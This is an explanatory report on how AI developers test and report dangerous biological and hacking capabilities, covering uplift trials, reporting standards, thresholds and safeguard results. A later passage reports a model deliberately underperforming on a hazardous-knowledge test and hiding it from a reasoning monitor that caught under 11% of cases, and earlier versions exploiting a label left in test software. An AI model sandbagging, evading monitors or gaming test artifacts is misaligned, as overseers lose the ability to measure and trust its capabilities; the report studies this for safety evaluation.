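Suppose a new model raises the chance of finding an engine's fault from 40% to 80% on engines it has never seen. Three people each want to restore an engine, which requires finding the fault, machining a new part and setting the timing. The steps are independent, and the first two people rely entirely on the model to find the fault.

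| Person | Finds the fault (%) | Machines the part (%) | Sets the timing (%) | Finishes with old model (%) | Finishes with new model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic who is poor at finding faults | 40, then 80 | 95 | 95 | 36 | 72 |
| Novice without a lathe | 40, then 80 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Master mechanic | 95, unaided | 95 | 95 | 86 | 86 |

The same 40-point gain doubles the first person's chance of finishing but doesn't change the other two's, because the novice can't complete the machining and the master didn't need the help. A trial with novices like this one would correctly find no uplift in finished engines, but that wouldn't show that the new model was no more useful than the old one.

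The novice's chance of finishing could also change suddenly without any change in either model's score. If a local workshop agreed to machine the part with 95% reliability, that chance would jump from zero to 38% with the new model, or 19% with the old one. This is a good reason to follow CSIS's advice and report the remaining physical constraints and human interventions along with a model's results.

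A real case from August 2026 shows a similar difference between actors. Researchers used AI models to generate thousands of possible genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS notes that this took expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The new ability is of little use to a novice, who has none of these, but a well-equipped laboratory already has most of them and might gain a great deal.

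### Do tests overstate the danger, or do trials understate it?

Some researchers think that high test scores exaggerate the danger because carrying out a plan is hard. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looked at eight AI developers and found that their published benchmarks had saturated rapidly. The implications were unclear because benchmarks nearly always leave out many real-world complexities. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues for more precise threat models and realistic, controlled experiments, and warns policymakers against requiring assessments that lack a sound method.

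Hong and colleagues argue that benchmark scores may mislead because experts write the questions in technical language, but people often read the results as a measure of how useful a model would be to a novice. A novice may not know which question to ask or notice that the answer is wrong. On this view, a benchmark score is better evidence of what a model can do for an expert than for a novice.

Other researchers think trials understate the danger, partly because novices may use models badly. Some Active Site participants hardly used the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Better training or easier tools could therefore increase uplift even if the models didn't improve.

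The trial's data give this explanation only limited support. People who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This doesn't refute the explanation, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training one group thoroughly in using a model and comparing it with a group given only basic training.

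Models also improve faster than researchers can run trials. Righetti counted four new leading models during the Active Site trial, and other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. A trial can therefore accurately measure a model that few people still use.

The dispute over whether to study novices or experts may matter most. Experts can make better use of a model, so they will probably benefit from it before novices do. If developers wait for a trial to show that novices can succeed, people with some training may by then have been getting dangerous help for a long time. SecureBio guesses that the first people to misuse AI this way will be those who were already "almost capable".

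The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths if they could. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people. If it had 200,000 biologists with doctorates, the expected number among them would be only 0.2. An expert would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger. But if one step blocks novices completely, as machining does in the engine example, experts are the greater danger if they have any chance of success. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm.

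Both camps can be right, each about a different group of people. The best evidence so far suggests that benchmark scores overstated how much models from mid-2025 helped novices in a laboratory. It is very weak evidence about trained biologists, for whom no comparable laboratory trial appears to exist. The claim that experts are the greater concern is plausible, but researchers have tested it least.

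### Regular trials to check the benchmarks

Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run a trial for every release. They can run benchmarks in that time, and the latest trial would help them interpret the scores. Righetti thinks benchmarks alone are no longer enough, because they were reassuring when models did worse than experts, and models now outscore experts on most of them.

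Righetti argues that the cost of trials is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while he puts the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. SecureBio sees a larger gap, with benchmarks costing tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a trial large enough to give clear results costing millions. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark cheaply on each new model, but Righetti replies that models often surpass the experts within months, and the benchmark then loses much of its value for ruling out danger.

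Two trials a year at the Active Site price would cost $3.8 million. Detecting a doubling of the low completion rate would take a trial with roughly 700 people, which would cost about $8.7 million at the same cost per participant. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the larger trial would probably cost less than that.

Righetti considers skilled staff a greater constraint than money, since setting up the trial took four people more than a year. SecureBio is less optimistic about the timetable and suggests that researchers might manage one trial a year. Even at Righetti's pace, a surrogate model would gain data from only two new trials a year. Researchers could get more data by giving separate groups different AI models, but each group would need enough participants for a useful comparison.

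Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can meaningfully reverse. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a model that people use through the developer's service, the developer can still strengthen the model's safeguards, but it can't do so once people have downloaded the model. The proposal also fails if even a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because these trials will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and a team trying to design something new has no established protocol to measure its success against. Such dangerous research would also need closer oversight than the Active Site trial, whose participants made only harmless materials.

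## How should graded results be reported and used in safety decisions?

Developers can't run a human trial before every release, so they rely mostly on test results to decide which safeguards a new model needs. Outsiders usually learn those results from the model report (or system card) that the developer publishes with the model. If the report gives a score of 48% and little else, readers can't tell whether that score is alarming.

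### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skill in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories, though some apply only to certain kinds of test. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20 of them. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Only information in the report counts, so a developer has to restate an expert baseline even if it appears in the benchmark's original paper.

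When reporting graded results, the developer should describe who might misuse the model, how, and which skill would help them. It should also state which scores, if any, would rule the danger in or out, and whether it chose them before the test, since a developer who chooses them afterwards can pick ones that suit the result. Readers also need a sample question and answer, with any dangerous parts removed, to judge how hard and how relevant the test is.

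Readers need to know how many tasks there were, how the developer scored them, and who wrote and checked the answer key, because a faulty key makes every score unreliable. If people graded the answers, the developer should report their qualifications, how often they agreed, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. If a model did the grading, the developer should name it and state whether anyone compared its marks with human ones, because some model graders have favoured models from their own family.

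The developer should report which version of the model it tested, because an early version may be weaker than the released one. It should also report which safeguards were on and what prompts, tools and computing budget it used. These descriptions need to be specific, because a phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" doesn't let a reader judge how hard the developer tried to elicit the capability.

McCaslin and colleagues expect a model's average and best scores to be the most informative in most cases, since even one dangerous answer could do harm. They also ask for the number of runs, a margin of error, and results under other test conditions. Reporting several conditions makes it harder to publish only flattering results.

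A developer that compares a model with human experts should describe who the experts were, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and pay they had, because "expert" can mean many things. Poorly motivated experts set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. If the developer compares models only with earlier models, each one can look like a small step up even after the absolute level of capability has become dangerous.

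In interpreting the results, the developer explains how the evidence supports its conclusion and what would have changed it. It also forecasts improvement over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months for a downloadable model, so that others have time to prepare. It reports any serious disagreements and how long its staff had to consider the results. McCaslin and colleagues mention past releases in which staff had only hours or days.

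STREAM's criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a report can get full marks even if the test was bad. No criterion covers whether the tasks were unseen. The first version of STREAM is for benchmarks, and human trials would need further criteria.

### How well do real reports do?

McCaslin and colleagues tried their STREAM criteria on several real reports but published only a made-up example grading. Nobody appears to have published a grading of recent reports against STREAM. Less formal comparisons suggest that reports vary widely. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150-page report, and complained that both companies described tests without giving the results.

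Even a detailed report can have gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers TroubleshootingBench, a test in which models find and fix errors in laboratory protocols that aren't available online. OpenAI gives the number of questions (156), the qualifications of the people who wrote them, and a baseline from 12 experts with PhDs. It also says it would find a score of 36.4% concerning, which is the experts' 80th percentile. All of these details would earn credit under STREAM. But in its written description of the test, OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded the short answers, how many runs it made or how uncertain the score is.

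GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%. With 156 questions, the margin of error is at least 8 percentage points, so the two decimal places imply far more precision than the test has. The concerning score is also uncertain. The 80th percentile of 12 experts is roughly the third-best expert's score, so testing a different 12 could have produced a noticeably different threshold.

### A minimum report for partial mastery

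A shorter reporting form could cover the information that matters most when a model has only part of a skill. It would have to include how novel the tasks are, which STREAM leaves out, and the distribution of scores, which STREAM encourages but doesn't require.

The table shows such a form completed for an invented test of an invented model. In the test, the model reads about a failed experiment on harmless bacteria, finds the fault, proposes a fix and writes a complete corrected procedure.

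| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat pathway covered | Troubleshooting on paper, for a trained biologist working alone. Does not cover obtaining materials or doing the lab work. |
| Task novelty | 40 unpublished failures from six laboratories. Most are new instances of known problem types; eight combine two faults. |
| Score distribution | Found the fault in 70% of runs, proposed a workable remedy in 45% and wrote a procedure with no critical error in 18%. Wrote such a procedure every time on 3 tasks, sometimes on 14 and never on 23. |
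| Number of runs | Five per task, 200 in total. 95% confidence interval for complete success on new tasks: 9% to 27%. |
| Baseline | 15 biologists with PhDs, ten tasks each, one attempt per task, with internet access but no AI: 30% complete success. |
| Elicitation | Best of three scaffolds, chosen on separate practice tasks. 10 million tokens per run; doubling the budget added two points. |
| Safeguards | Off for the results above. With safeguards on, the model refused 150 of 200 runs and succeeded in 8 (4%). |
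| Known faults | Two tasks have disputed answers. The model never solved either; without them, its score is 19%. |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Set in advance: an upper confidence limit below 10% would have ruled out concern. A score of 15% triggers a human trial, and 30% triggers stronger safeguards. |

The developer can't rule out the danger, because the upper confidence limit is 27%. The score of 18% is high enough to trigger a human trial but too low to trigger stronger safeguards. A reader who disagrees can use the same entries to argue for another decision, for example by pointing out that the model proposed a workable remedy in 45% of runs and that an expert might be able to turn many of those into complete procedures.

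The model also solved 17 of the 40 tasks, or 43%, at least once in five attempts. That figure would matter most to someone who could quickly tell which attempt was right, which is difficult in a laboratory. Comparing it with the experts' 30% would be unfair because the experts had only one attempt at each task.

### Results before and after safeguards

The invented model scores 18% without safeguards and 4% with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report both, because different combinations call for different decisions:

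| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous skill found | Refuses dangerous requests | Release is probably safe, even for download |
| No dangerous skill found | Often complies | Release may be safe, but fix the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous skill | Refuses dangerous requests | Offer only restricted access through the developer's own service |
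| Dangerous skill | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Real results rarely fit these rows, because skill and refusal are both matters of degree. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into harmful hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, if attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model's own refusals. They would also have to get past OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring. Because people keep inventing new tricks, a test with safeguards on can only give a lower limit on what an attacker could obtain.

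Bowen and colleagues found in March 2025 that developers rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic reported only on a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term. Meta published a single sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because developers gave them no other access.

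Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's best performance. In one of OpenAI's tests, models predict how mutations change a human protein. The ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, while a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. Retraining a model to stop refusing may damage some of its skills. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the sensible choice for estimating danger.

### What security keeps out of public reports

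Some details, such as test questions about a dangerous procedure or a method for getting around safeguards, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave these out without losing marks if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers have to trust the body, so the statement should make clear whether the body's staff judged the testing sound or only confirmed receiving the files.

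When a developer can't publish full results, Bowen and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, a statement of whether the model crossed each threshold. That omits too much about partial mastery, because with a threshold of 30%, models that scored 2% and 29% would both be reported as "not crossed". A developer could instead publish a range, such as 15–30%, which would warn readers without helping an attacker much.

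A step-by-step skill profile is harder to publish safely than an overall score. It would help defenders, but attackers could also use it to choose which steps to give to the model. It seems better to publish the overall score and share the profile privately.

### From a score to a threshold

Evaluators can rule out a danger when a model fails an easy test, and can confirm one when it succeeds at a very realistic task. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below the novices' average of 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that it has the skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

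Results often fall between these two cases, and the developer may then act as though the danger were present. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra's biological skill. The company calls a model's capability "High" if it might meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and uses four tests to decide this. GPT-6 Astra scored above the level of concern on three of them, and OpenAI treated it as High to be cautious, adding that laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion.

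One of the three results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, where the level of concern was 80%, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong and 90% if they counted as right. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is consistent with a precautionary approach.

A developer can also set an early-warning level, a lower score at which it starts preparing. Suppose a developer must have stronger safeguards ready when a model reaches 50% on some test. New models' scores rise about four points a month, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguards take two months to build. If a model scores just below the warning level, scores might rise 12 points before the next test and another eight while the developer builds the safeguards. The warning level should therefore be no higher than 30%, and lower to allow for better elicitation.

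This calculation assumes steady progress, but end-to-end success can jump suddenly, as it did on the Zero Energy cyber range. An early-warning level for such a task would have to use milestones, because the success rate can stay at zero until it is too late to prepare.

### Why ruling out stops working

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. A model with the skill would pass an easy test 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 5% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the skill drops to about 0.3%, so the failure is convincing evidence that it lacks the skill.

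As models improve, even those without the dangerous skill learn to pass the easy test, perhaps 95% of the time. The new model will probably pass too, but passing raises the evaluator's estimate of the chance that it has the skill only from 20% to about 21%. The test is then almost useless for identifying models with the skill, although nobody has shown that the new model is dangerous. Many biology tests now have this problem because the best models outscore experts.

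In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people obtain biological weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its newer policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. An overall assessment can take account of partial mastery, but outsiders find it harder to tell which result would have changed the decision.

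Harder tests can let evaluators rule out a hazardous capability again, but evaluators then have to decide how low a score is reassuring. OpenAI used four biological prediction tasks to check whether GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", its highest level. The model scored below the level of concern on all four, including 0.528 against 0.600 on one task and 0.40 against 0.60 on another. OpenAI set the levels of concern for three of the tasks partly through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said this was difficult. It had still not set one for the simulated laboratory task that GPT-6.2 Astra took in November.

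A flaw in the test can also cause a very low score. In an older test that OpenAI is retiring, models had to find the one protein among five that would bind to a target. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, although picking one protein at random should be right about 20% of the time. The model wasn't told how many of the five would bind, so it may have chosen several or none. Some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label left in the test's software that only one would. These problems make the test a poor basis for ruling out a capability.

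Ruling out a capability also assumes that the model is trying. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide that it was doing this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed without being told to, though this isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra does so.

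### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level in hacking and that OpenAI couldn't rule this out. OpenAI tightened security around the model and continued testing. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

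Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from start to finish when given only a general goal.

The automated evidence began with ExploitBench, the public test of 41 known browser flaws, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

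OpenAI's experts then tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, with no published solution to remember. *Path to Astra* doesn't state how often these attacks succeeded, but even one success proves that the model can sometimes find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software.

The remaining judgement concerns the word "many" in OpenAI's first condition. One browser and one operating system are only two targets, though important ones. OpenAI had to decide that the successes would generalise, even though the model did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The later Zero Energy result supports this decision, within the limits of that test.

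### Anthropic's decisions on novel weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns help with novel ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, the same conclusion it had drawn about Mythos 5 in June.

Anthropic relied on automated tests and on evaluations with human participants. In its outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the conclusion depended heavily on the human evaluations. This dependence is a weakness because the published human evaluations have been small and are slow to repeat. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May, for Claude Opus 4.8.

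Readers comparing decisions over time also need to know which wording of the threshold applied. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that is excellent at half of the necessary steps could plausibly meet the older wording and not the newer one.

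Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, based on a comparison with Mythos 5. This saves much testing and is reasonable if Opus 5 is no better than Mythos 5 at any step that matters, but an overall comparison can't establish that when skills are uneven. Any mistake in the judgement about Mythos 5 would also carry over to Opus 5.

Anthropic's conclusion rests more on judgement than OpenAI's conclusion about hacking. OpenAI had working attacks as evidence, while Anthropic had to argue from not having seen a sufficiently worrying result. This is largely because nobody can safely ask a model to prove that it can develop a novel weapon. OpenAI was in much the same position when it decided that GPT-6 Astra had not reached Critical in biology.

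The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If OpenAI was wrong about Astra's hacking skill, it delayed a product and inconvenienced some legitimate users, but if Anthropic was wrong about CB-2, people might not find out until someone misused the model. This is a strong reason for developers to state publicly, before testing, which results they would take to mean that a model had crossed the threshold.

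### Legal duties

The law now requires some disclosure, mostly of developers' policies rather than individual test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

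Such a rule is only as strict as the framework the developer writes. The same study scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Many companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, which makes those commitments hard to violate.

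According to Bowen and colleagues, the second draft of the EU code would have required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, although they warned that later drafts might drop this requirement.
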